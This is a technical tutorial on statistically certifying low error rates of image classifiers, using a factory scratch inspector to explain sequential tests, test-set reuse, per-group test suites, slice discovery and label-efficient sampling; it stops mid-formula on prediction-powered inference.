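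There are tests that remain valid however often the tester looks. One way to build them is to treat the test as a series of bets. A tester starts with one euro and bets against the claim that the inspector misses 0.2% of scratches or more. Every scratch it catches multiplies her money by 0.999/0.998, and every miss halves it. If the miss rate is exactly 0.2%, the game is fair:

0.998 × (0.999/0.998) + 0.002 × 0.5 = 1.

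If the miss rate is higher, she loses money on average. In a fair game, the chance of reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long she plays. She can therefore check her money after every part and pass the inspector once she has 20 euros.

Without a miss, this takes 2,992 scratched parts, twice as many as the zero-error test. But one miss makes the test only about 693 parts longer instead of ending it. The general rule in *ACTIS* is to stop when the stake has grown by a factor of 1/α. A *confidence sequence* applies the same idea to bounds. It gives a bound after every image, and the chance that any of these bounds is wrong is at most α. Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967, according to *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which uses them to audit labels.

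Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, also tells the tester when to give up. In the factory, she could pass the inspector once her money reaches 16 euros and fail it once her money drops below about 21 cents. The risk of a wrong pass is about 5%, and an inspector that misses 0.1% of scratches passes about 80% of the time. Such an inspector needs about 6,200 scratched parts on average to get a verdict, compared with 9,718 in a fixed-size test with similar power. An inspector that misses three of the first 500 scratches fails at the third miss.

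*Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) used Wald's test on classifiers that predict whether a simulated machine, such as a quadcopter, can get into a dangerous state. It tested six kinds of classifiers on four machines against two requirements, and only 3 of the 48 tests needed more than 10,000 samples. One requirement allowed at most 0.2% of all samples to be dangerous states that the classifier labeled safe. Many classifiers passed it after about 2,300 samples, the fewest the test allows.

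These results prove less than they seem to. Wald's test compares two error rates, and Phan and colleagues set them at 0.1% and 0.3%, on either side of the 0.2% limit. Their 1% risk of a wrong pass applies only to classifiers with a rate of 0.3% or more. A classifier with a rate of exactly 0.2% would pass about three times in ten. Half of their samples were dangerous states, so an error rate of 0.2% over all samples corresponds to missing 0.4% of the dangerous ones. A certifier should set the higher rate equal to the limit, as in the factory example, and define the error rate as the share of scratched parts missed.

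The choice of method matters too. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound that is valid at every look and adds the following margin to the measured error rate:

√(ln(2 × log₂(2n)/α) / (2n)).

A margin of five percentage points requires about 1,200 samples, which is manageable. But the margin doesn't shrink when errors are rare. Even if the classifier missed nothing, the factory would need about 840,000 scratched parts to reach 0.2%, compared with 2,992 in the betting test.

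### Testing again after a repair

Suppose the inspector misses 5 of 1,497 scratches and fails. The engineers study the five photographs, add similar ones to the training set, retrain the classifier and run it on the same 1,497 parts. This time it catches every scratch. The zero-error formula gives a bound of 0.2%, but the bound is invalid because the engineers used the test to choose what to fix. The new version may have learned little more than those five scratches, and its miss rate on the production line may still be close to 0.3%.

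*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end. The usual correction for several tests, dividing α by the number of tests, works if all versions of the classifier exist before the first test. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) points out that it fails when each version depends on how the last one did.

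Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how large a test set must be for its reuse to be valid. Their example is a test that measures accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% confidence.

| Use of the test set | Labelled images |
|---|---|
| One version | about 46,000 |
| 32 versions, developers learn no results | about 63,000 |
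| 32 versions, developers learn "pass" or "fail" after each | about 157,000 |
| 32 versions, a new test set for each | about 2 million |

The third row is based on the number of possible test histories. If developers learn only "pass" or "fail" after each of 32 tests, there are 2^32 histories, and each leads to one particular next version. The tester divides α by 2^32 to cover them all. The number of images needed grows only logarithmically with this divisor, so it rises by a factor of 3.4.

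The factory can do better, because it stops at the first pass. Every result before then is a "fail", so only one sequence of results can precede each attempt. For five attempts, dividing α by five is enough, and each version must catch 2,301 scratches in a row instead of 1,497. But the engineers must not learn how many scratches the inspector missed or see any of the photographs. That rules out the most obvious repair, looking at the missed scratches and training on more like them.

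If the engineers need to see the misses, the factory has to draw new parts for the next test. The old ones are still useful for development, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, recommends turning a used test set into a validation set. Even with new parts, a version can pass by luck. If five versions each miss 0.2% of scratches, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Testing each version at 99% confidence keeps that chance below 5%, but the five tests would take 11,505 scratched parts, more than two years' supply.

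If the factory doesn't know how many versions there will be, it can allow a risk of 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half the previous risk for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. In a zero-error test, each new version then needs only 346 more scratched parts than the one before.

The US medical regulator, the FDA, faces the same problem with software that marks suspicious spots in medical scans. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA discourages manufacturers from reusing test images but recognises that new ones are hard to get. It says manufacturers who want to reuse images should set a small, fixed limit on how many times each one can be used, log every access and let developers see only summary results. They should also report results separately for new and reused images, because a classifier that does much better on the reused ones has probably adapted to them.

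In research, reusing test sets has done less damage than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) mentions a new test set for MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, which showed no sign that classifiers had adapted to the old one. The new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues collected supported the same conclusion. But those studies mostly concern researchers who compared overall scores, so they offer little reassurance about engineers who study each missed scratch and retrain the classifier until the misses disappear.

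Comparing a new version of a classifier directly with the old one can reduce the labeling needed. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, notes that when two classifiers give the same answer for an image, they are either both right or both wrong. The error rate can therefore rise by no more than the share of images on which they disagree, which can be measured without labels. In replayed tests of 785 pairs of classifiers, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any labels.

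For rare defects, the two versions would have to disagree very rarely. If they disagree on 20 parts in a million, the new one could still miss 20 scratches that the old one caught, and the yearly total of missed scratches could rise from 10 to 30. But the factory can run both versions on the line and inspect every part that the old one labels "scratched" and the new one labels "sound", because only these can be new misses.

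### Many photographs of few parts

All these calculations assume that the images are independent. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) shows how much this assumption can matter. In its system, a small model answers a question about an image twice, first from the whole image and then after zooming in. If the two answers agree and the model is confident in both, the system accepts the answer without consulting a larger model. It accepted 681 answers this way, and all were right.

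If these were 681 independent trials, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.44% at 95% confidence. But the answers concern only 182 different pictures. One of the question sets asks every question in eight versions, with four orders of the possible answers and two image resolutions. A model that can read a sign in one version will probably read it in the others. Ding and Zhang therefore count pictures instead of answers. None of the 182 pictures led to a wrong accepted answer, so the bound is

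1 − 0.05^(1/182) ≈ 1.63%,

almost four times as high. This bound concerns the chance that a picture leads to at least one wrong accepted answer. It also assumes that the 182 pictures are independent draws from those the system would accept, which is doubtful for pictures from public test collections.

In the factory, dependence comes from how the tester selects the parts. If she draws each part at random from the year's production, the draws are independent, even though parts from the same paint batch resemble each other. But she might save work by picking 300 batches at random and testing five scratched parts from each. If the inspector misses none of these 1,500 parts, the cautious approach is to count the 300 batches, which bounds the share of batches with a miss at 1%.

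That is often too pessimistic, because parts from one batch aren't identical. A common approximation divides the number of parts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of parts per batch and *r* measures how strongly errors within a batch are correlated. With five parts per batch and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,500 parts count as about 1,071 independent parts, and the bound is 0.28%. However, the tester can't estimate the correlation from a test in which the classifier made no errors. If she has no other evidence about the correlation, she should count batches instead of parts.

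### What the bound leaves open

A pass bounds only the average error rate. If the inspector misses 10 scratches a year, about one in 100,000 parts labelled "sound" is scratched, but a worker at the packing table can't tell from this whether the part he is holding is scratched.

The bound also doesn't cover parts that the tester could not have drawn. Suppose the factory starts painting some parts green, and 1% of the scratched parts are now green. The inspector could miss every one of these, and the test would not rule this out. The proven bound for the total would then be 0.99 × 0.2% + 1%, or about 1.2%, which is 60 missed scratches a year instead of 10.

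## Building a test suite whose pass marks are error rates

A program passes a conventional test suite only if it gets every case right. A suite for the scratch inspector has to tolerate a few errors, but not if they all fall on one kind of part. It can do this by testing groups of images and passing or failing each group on its error rate.

### What one test consists of

Each entry in the suite describes a group of images and gives its tolerated error rate, confidence level and acceptance number. With a confidence level of 95% throughout, the factory's suite might look like this:

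| Group | Tolerated error rate | Images | Acceptance number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched blue parts | 0.2% missed | 1,497 | 0 |
| Scratched red parts | 0.2% missed | 1,497 | 0 |
| Sound parts | 0.1% rejected | 6,294 | 2 |
| Scratches shorter than 3 mm | 1% missed | 473 | 1 |
| Scratches at the edge of a part | 1% missed | 473 | 1 |

The first three rows come from the factory's requirement. Their images are random samples of normal production, so together they show how many errors to expect in a year. The last two rows are *challenge sets*, which the factory added to test cases where it suspects the inspector is weak. Their limits can be looser. If short scratches make up 5% of all scratches, or 250 a year, a 1% miss rate among them would cause only 2.5 of the ten misses allowed.

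This kind of pass mark works only if the tester draws the images at random from the group. She can do that for short scratches, but not for a collection like ImageNet-A, which includes only photographs that had fooled a particular network.

The tester should never pool the results of the two kinds of test. Suppose the inspector misses 3 of 1,000 randomly drawn scratches and 60 of 1,000 short ones. The pooled miss rate is 3.15%, about ten times the rate in production, because short scratches make up more than half of the pooled images instead of 5%. A supplier could also lower the measured miss rate from 0.3% to 0.15%, and appear to meet the limit, by adding 1,000 deep, obvious scratches to the random sample.

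Challenge sets also cannot replace the random sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that when a filter selects documents for review, labeling only the selected documents cannot give an upper bound on how many relevant ones the filter left out. Similarly, an inspector that passes every challenge set could still miss any number of the scratches that belong to none of them. The random sample includes such scratches, but 1,500 random scratches include only about 75 short ones, too few to show that the miss rate among short scratches is below 1%.

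### Twenty groups and one decision

Suppose a suite has 20 groups with a tolerated error rate of 1% each, and the factory accepts a classifier only if it passes in all of them. If each test has at most a 5% risk of a wrong pass, the risk of wrongly accepting a classifier is also at most 5%, even with 20 tests. A classifier that should be rejected has an error rate above 1% in at least one group, say parts in dim light. To be accepted, it has to pass the test for dim light, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The other 19 tests can only make acceptance less likely.

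Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, apply this rule to new versions of a model and note that it holds even if the results for different groups are related. Statisticians call it an intersection–union test, and *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) traces it to a 1982 paper by Berger. The real risk of a wrong pass is often well below 5%. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests that should both fail, where the chance that both pass by luck is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%.

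The difficulty is that a good classifier has to pass 20 times. The zero-error test for a limit of 1% needs 299 images per group. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.1% in every group, a tenth of the limit, gets through all 20 tests with probability

0.999^(20 × 299) ≈ 0.25%.

It would fail 399 times out of 400. Larger tests that forgive a few errors solve this problem:

| Images per group | Acceptance number | Chance of passing one group | Chance of passing all 20 |
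|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 0.25% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 18% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 99.6% | 93% |

The last row takes 20,000 images instead of 5,980. Each additional group also makes it harder for a good classifier to pass, so the factory should include a group only if a high error rate there would matter.

### When several tests need a correction

Schweighofer and colleagues want the tests of all requirements to share one overall risk α. They suggest the usual *Bonferroni correction*, which divides α by the number of tests. This is unnecessary for a single decision that requires every group to pass, and with 20 groups it would raise the number of images needed for each zero-error test from 299 to 597. Zhang and colleagues simulated 32 groups, one of which had an error rate slightly above the limit. The uncorrected rule accepted the model in 2.6% of trials. Dividing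 α by 32 lowered this to 0.05%, far below the allowed 5%.

The correction is needed if the factory certifies the groups separately, for instance by approving the inspector for whichever colours and sizes pass. If the true error rate is exactly 1% in all 20 groups, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%, the same as for 20 versions of one classifier. Dividing α by 20 brings this back below 5%. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives the general rule that the tester has to adjust the significance level if one success is enough, but if every test must succeed, she has to adjust the power instead, usually by using more data.

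Choosing the best of several classifiers after seeing the results also requires a correction. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than allowed. When any candidate that passed an uncorrected 5% test could be deployed, a bad one was deployed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing α by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. Another solution is to fix the order of the candidates in advance, test them one by one at 5% and stop at the first failure.

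### Groups that experts name and groups they overlook

The simplest way to find groups is to ask people who know the task. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist sorted 643 hip fractures by type. A network had missed 1.9% of them overall, but it missed about 9% of fractures in the neck of the thigh bone, 10% of subtle fractures, and none of the 192 moderately displaced fractures.

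The network missed four of only 38 subtle fractures, so its true miss rate on them is very uncertain, with an upper bound of about 22%. The radiologist's list showed where to collect more images, but there were too few existing images to establish how weak the network was. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also point out that a list can contain only what its author thinks of, and that new treatments can make it outdated.

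The researchers found another group by looking through the mistakes of a network meant to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, and tested the network on each group separately. They measured the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a random one without, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those with no drain.

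About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Somebody can do an audit like this without a list of groups, but they have to recognise the pattern, which is hard if the group appears only two or three times among the errors.

Existing records may not help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical classifiers fail don't always match the information developers have, such as age or hospital. The factory records each part's colour and when it was made, but probably not whether a scratch runs parallel to the brush marks.

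### Software that searches for weak groups

Several programs look for weak groups automatically by turning each image into a list of numbers that describe its content, then searching for clusters of similar images with many errors. In the chest X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that even a simple clustering method separated most of the images with drains from the rest. Drains appeared in 84% of the cases in a cluster with few errors, but in 17% of those in a cluster with many. On X-rays of bones, the same method found almost nothing useful.

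*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested programs that search for groups of images on which a classifier does poorly. It used 1,235 tasks in which the researchers already knew a weak group, for example because they had made it rare in the training data. Earlier programs found the known group in at most 23% of the tasks. The paper's own program, also called Domino, describes images with a network trained on pictures and their captions, and it found the group in 36%. A test suite that relied on Domino alone would therefore have lacked tests for nearly two thirds of these groups.

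Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared newer programs in *CB-SLICE* on four collections with known weak groups, such as land birds photographed over water. They counted how many of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster belonged to the known group. For ordinary networks, Domino averaged 44% to 75%, depending on the collection. Their own program reached 78% to 100%, but it works only with networks that first predict features such as "medium size" and then derive the label from them.

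Success on known groups may not carry over to unknown ones. Zhang et al. (2025) observe in *GH-ESD* that the usual datasets contain simplified correlations, such as the one between a bird and its background. The groups on which a classifier does poorly in practice can be narrower. In the bird pictures, the network was right about 80% of the time on land birds against water backgrounds, and one cluster of its errors came from birds whose size it had also misjudged.

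People must still work out what the images in a cluster have in common, and they often get it wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer-science students clusters of images and asked them to describe the group on which a network performed poorly. The researchers then tested the network on new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower.

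| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| Clusters from a program called PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Clusters from Domino | 73% |

A description that fitted most images in a cluster was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs pick out the failures within a larger group on which the network does well overall. For instance, a program may find a cluster of misclassified photographs of broccoli on pizza even though the network classifies most such photographs correctly. A tester should therefore treat each cluster as a guess and measure the error rate on new images of the same kind before adding the group to the suite.

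Some weak groups differ in image quality rather than in what the images show. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) sorted chest X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain, which depends on factors such as sharpness and noise. Accuracy varied more between these clusters than between random ones, in some cases almost twice as much. The researchers argue that clustering by a network's own features can hide such groups, because training teaches the network to ignore differences in image quality. X-rays with unusual patterns of detail were often harder for the network to classify, but in one collection they were easier for two of the three conditions. For the factory, this suggests testing photographs from a camera that produces slightly blurred or noisy images as a separate group.

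### Changing an image without changing the answer

A tester can also change an image in a way that should leave its label the same, as Hu and colleagues did with frost and blur. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a change of one pixel could alter a network's answer about 30% of the time. The test shrank each photograph and placed it in a larger frame, a format absent from the networks' training data. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) instead imitated a slight turn of the camera. A random one-pixel shift changed the label from DINOv2, a large network from Meta, on 2.4% of photographs, and at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed it on about 6.5%. For the older ResNet-50, the figures were 5.5% and 13.6%.

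If an image has only one correct label and the classifier's answer changes, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, which gives a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose a one-pixel shift changes the inspector's answer on 1% of scratched parts. The inspector misses the scratch in one of the two photographs of each such part, so its average miss rate over the original and shifted photographs is at least 0.5%. If both positions are equally common on the line, it has failed. If the answers never change, the factory learns much less, because the inspector could be missing the same scratches in both photographs.

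Larger changes produce more errors. In *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020), three classifiers got 23% of images wrong after changes to the whole picture and 39% after changes to the objects in it. Like the results of Hu and colleagues, these percentages depend on which changes are chosen and do not measure how often the classifiers are wrong in use.

The change must also leave the correct answer the same. *DeepTest* (2017) tested networks that steer cars and found that rotating a picture could change the correct steering angle, so some apparent errors were false alarms. In the factory, blurring a photograph until a thin scratch disappears would create the same problem.

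### Corruption sets and generated images

A *corruption set* is a collection of labelled photographs damaged in standard ways, such as with noise, blur, fog or frost. The best known, ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), has 15 kinds of damage at five strengths each. The standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 76% of the undamaged photographs but only about 39% of the damaged ones.

Such a set is useful for comparing classifiers and finding which kinds of image damage reduce their accuracy most, but its average score has little meaning for a particular factory. A camera in a closed inspection booth is never exposed to fog, but its lens may collect a film of paint, which ImageNet-C doesn't include. If the inspector does badly on blurred images, the factory should photograph scratched parts through a dirty lens and make those photographs a separate group.

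Generated images can show conditions that are hard to photograph. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes work with SmartInside AI, a company that inspects power lines. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how well its software would work in Canadian snow, so it added snow to the photographs by computer. Some of the resulting images were useless. In one, the snow hid so much that even an expert could not have found a defect, and another had snowflakes in places that made no sense.

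The researchers built a program that compares each altered picture with the original in 13 ways and refers uncertain cases to a person. It sorted valid from invalid pictures with an average accuracy of 97%. The remaining mistakes can matter when the tolerated error rate is low. If 3% of the generated pictures in a group are invalid and the classifier fails on all of them, a true error rate of 0.5% will look like about 3.5%. Passing a test on generated snow also doesn't prove that the classifier can handle real snow, which may look different. Generated images are therefore best for finding suspected weaknesses, which the tester can then check with real photographs.

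### Neuron coverage

Engineers often judge a conventional test suite by *code coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is no use for a neural network, because almost any image runs all the code. In 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore* called *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates above a chosen level.

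Their program altered images to activate inactive neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task give different answers. It found thousands of errors in networks for recognising images, steering cars and detecting harmful software, on average one per second on an ordinary laptop. The search works, but because it also targeted disagreements directly, its success doesn't prove that a suite with higher neuron coverage is better.

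In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test images with and without a push towards higher coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected errors, less natural images and a narrower range of predicted labels.

Tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss an error, as with the two-unit network that missed scratches of about 3 mm. A 2.5 mm scratch activates one unit and a 4 mm scratch activates the other, so these two tests reach 100% neuron coverage, and the network passes both. Neuron coverage doesn't account for how often each kind of image occurs in use, so it can't serve as a pass mark or replace any images in the random sample.

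Neuron activity can still suggest groups to test. Tian and colleagues' program for finding easily confused labels also looks for pairs of labels that a network treats differently when a third is present. One network often labelled a man with a baby as a woman, and its neuron activity for "baby" was much closer to its activity for "woman" than for "man". On average, 66.8% of the program's reports of this kind were correct, so the tester has to check each one with labelled images.

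### Comparing two versions

Suppose the factory runs an old and a new version of a classifier on the same 10,000 images. The old one makes 60 errors and the new one 45. If the two were equally good and had been tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the new one would still make at least 15 fewer errors by chance about 9% of the time.

Using the same images gives a clearer answer. Suppose both versions are wrong on 35 images. These reveal nothing about which version is better, and neither do the images that both get right. Only 35 others matter: 25 that only the old version gets wrong and 10 that only the new one gets wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 10 or fewer new errors among 35 is

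Σ (from i = 0 to 10) C(35, i) / 2^35 ≈ 0.8%.

*McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, compares two versions of a classifier using only the images that exactly one of them gets wrong. It needs at least five such images. With four, a new version that was no better than the old one would still be right on all four 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. Two classifiers that each miss 0.2% of scratches may differ on only two or three of 1,500 scratched parts, too few for the test.

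An inconclusive test is dangerous if the factory treats it as permission to update. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that made one of 32 groups slightly worse than allowed. A rule that released the update unless the test proved harm let it through in 99.7% of trials. Requiring proof that every group stayed within its limit reduced the release rate to 2.6%. With more groups, the first rule became even more lenient because its correction for multiple tests made harm harder to prove.

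Requiring proof can block updates that raise average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks on handwritten digits and allowed accuracy to fall by at most three percentage points for any digit. Further training raised the average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the method rejected every update because it had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. In that case, the factory should keep the old version until it has more images.

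Small permitted losses can also add up. If each update may raise the miss rate for scratches by 0.05 percentage points, four updates could double it from 0.2% to 0.4%. The factory can avoid this by testing each version against the original limit as well as against its predecessor.

### After a single alarming failure

Suppose the inspector labelled a part "sound" despite an obvious scratch beside a drilled hole, and a customer returned it. The inspector may have missed only this scratch, or it may miss many scratches beside holes.

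First, the factory should look for the property that caused the error. Its engineers can photograph the part again, changing its angle, its position and the lighting one at a time, and note which changes alter the label. They can also cover the hole in the picture. If the inspector then finds the scratch, "scratches beside a hole" is a reasonable guess at the property, but it is still a guess, like the students' descriptions.

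Next, the tester randomly selects parts with scratches beside holes and counts how many scratches the classifier misses. She leaves out the returned part because she did not select it at random. Suppose about 50 scratches a year are beside holes, and she tests 50 of them.

| Misses among 50 | Measured miss rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Highest yearly number of misses at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
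| 0 | 0% | 5.8% | 3 |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 10 |

If there are five misses, the misses in this group may be using up the factory's whole yearly allowance, and the inspector needs repair. If there are none, the returned part was probably one of the tolerated misses, and retraining the inspector because of it could do more harm than good.

If the group matters, it becomes a new entry in the suite. The factory might allow a miss rate of 5%, or 2.5 missed scratches a year, and test each new version on a fresh sample of 59 scratches beside holes, with an acceptance number of zero. Because these scratches are rare, the factory can make more for development by scratching sound parts with a nail. For the pass mark it needs scratches from its own production, since a nail may leave marks that are easier to see.

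## Measuring rare errors with fewer labelled images

When a good classifier is tested on random images, almost all the labels go to images it gets right. Among 300,000 random parts from the factory, an inspector whose error rate is exactly at its limit would miss only about three scratches. A tester can learn more from the same number of labels by choosing more of the images where errors are likely and then correcting for the uneven selection. This works well for estimating an error rate, but much less well for proving that the rate is below a limit.

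### Dividing the labels between easy and hard images

Suppose 95% of the images in use are easy and a classifier gets 0.02% of them wrong, while the other 5% are hard and it gets 2% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.119%. The tester doesn't know these rates. But she can use stratified sampling with two groups of unlabelled images, sorted for instance by the classifier's confidence. Her estimate is again the weighted sum

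p̂ = Σ W_h × k_h / n_h,

where W_h is the share of group h in use, n_h is the number of images she labels from it, and k_h is the number of errors among them. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically lies from the truth, is

√(Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h),

where p_h is the group's true error rate. It is smallest if n_h is proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), a rule that statisticians call *Neyman allocation*. The table shows how it compares with other ways of dividing 10,000 labels.

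| Division of the labels | Easy images | Hard images | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in use | 9,500 | 500 | 0.034 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.021 |
| Neyman allocation | 6,574 | 3,426 | 0.020 |
| Mostly hard images | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.043 |

A simple random sample would need about 28,500 labels to match the 0.020. The equal split comes close to 0.020, so the tester needs only a rough idea of the two error rates. But putting nearly all the labels on hard images is worse than random sampling, because the easy group still produces 16% of the errors and 1,000 labels are too few to estimate its error rate precisely.

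The gain depends on how well the tester can sort the images. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by how likely a network was to get them right. This made the estimate about ten times as efficient on CIFAR-10 and five times on photographs of cars, but did not help on Dmlab Frames. They recommend labelling images from each group in proportion to how often that group occurs in use, which is safe and often helps when accuracy differs widely between groups. It barely helps in the example above, where the classifier is right on 98% of even the hard images.

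### Giving each image a weight

*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to single images. The tester draws image x with probability q(x) instead of p(x), its probability in use, and multiplies the result by the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). Her estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(x_i) × z_i,

where z_i is 1 if the classifier is wrong on the i-th image and 0 if it is right. An error on an image that she draws ten times as often as it occurs in use therefore counts as a tenth of an error. The average result of one draw is

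Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × z(x) = Σ p(x) × z(x),

which is the true error rate. This holds for any q that gives every misclassified image some chance of selection. The ideal q would select only misclassified images and give the exact rate after a single draw, but the tester would have to know all the errors already. In practice she relies on a *guide*, a cheap prediction of where the errors are.

Arief, Cen and colleagues tested MicronNet, a small network that recognises traffic signs, in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*. They took one correctly classified picture of each kind of sign and added random noise to every pixel. Their method, Deep Importance Sampling, trains another network to predict which noisy pictures MicronNet will misclassify. It then searches for the most probable noise patterns among the predicted failures, draws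 new noise around those patterns and weights the results.

With weak noise, MicronNet was wrong about twice in a million pictures. Deep Importance Sampling needed 418,983 pictures to estimate this rate to within 10%, and random sampling needed 18.2 million, about 43 times as many. The paper's introduction puts the factor at 50. The figure for random sampling looks too low, because a standard error of 10% requires about 100 observed errors, which would take about 50 million pictures at this error rate. With stronger noise and an error rate of 0.086%, Deep Importance Sampling needed half as many pictures as random sampling.

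The rate of two errors in a million was measured with random noise added to a few fixed pictures, not with photographs from the street. On the German traffic-sign benchmark's photographs, MicronNet is wrong 1.3% of the time, thousands of times as often. The researchers could calculate the weights because they had chosen the noise themselves, whereas nobody has a formula for the probability of a street scene. The method also saved computing time rather than human labels, since the researchers already knew which sign each picture showed. The search for the first 100 noise patterns alone took 72 hours.

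### Choosing from a pool of real photographs

A tester with a large pool of N unlabelled photographs from actual use needs no such formula, because each has probability 1/N. She only has to decide which ones to label.

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presents *cross-entropy sampling*, which selects a small set of images that resembles the whole pool. It starts with 30 random images. It then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the selection closest to the pool, as measured by the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. The estimated error rate is the share of errors in the final selection. In tests with 35 to 180 labels on MNIST, ImageNet and a set of road images for steering a car, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. For a network that was right 98.7% of the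 time, it needed about 30% fewer.

Li and colleagues also tried grouping images by the classifier's confidence. For three well-trained digit classifiers, this reduced the variance (the square of the standard error) to between 20% and 38% of its value under random sampling. When they trained networks on data with the labels of two digits swapped, the same method tripled or nearly quadrupled the variance. Confidence is a poor basis for grouping images when a classifier doesn't suit its conditions of use, and the test is meant to detect that mismatch.

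Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight methods on nine classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on two steering networks. They used budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels and repeated every test 30 times. For the classifiers, these methods were most often among the best three:

| Goal | Best method | How it selects images |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate, with large misses counting heavily | Gradient-based sampling | Takes the next image from the group where a label should reduce the variance most |
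| Accurate estimate in a typical test | Stratified sampling | Takes more images from groups in which the guide's values vary more |
| Many misclassified images | DeepEST | Searches adaptively for clusters of likely errors |
| Both a good estimate and many errors | Unequal-probability sampling | Draws each image in proportion to its predicted risk |

Most methods estimated accuracy about equally well, and simple random sampling was among the best three in half of the comparisons. Cross-entropy sampling was never among the best three for classifiers. The methods differed far more in how many errors they found. With 200 labels on MNIST, random sampling found 14.6 errors on average, while DeepEST, using the classifier's confidence to choose images, found 80.5. Finding more errors helps engineers repair a classifier. But the classifiers in this study were right only 57% to 95% of the time, so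 the ranking may not hold for one that is right 99.9% of the time.

*Active testing* selects one image at a time and can use the labels it has already collected to choose the next. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, draw each image in proportion to the loss that a second model predicts for it. They give the m-th of M selected images the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1),

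where q_m is the probability with which they selected it. If all remaining images were equally likely, q_m would be 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight would be 1, as in a random sample. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and on a set of clothing pictures, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Several separately trained networks together made a good guide. The classifier's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling in one test, because it missed many of the classifier's confident mistakes.

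*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same weights to language models. When Kossen and colleagues left the weights out, they clearly overestimated the loss, because the images they had selected were harder than average.

### Adding labels from a machine

A second model can also label the whole pool, with people checking a small part of its work. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label. For an error rate, their estimate is

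p̂ = (1/N) × Σ g(x_j) + (1/n) × Σ (z_i − g(x_i)),

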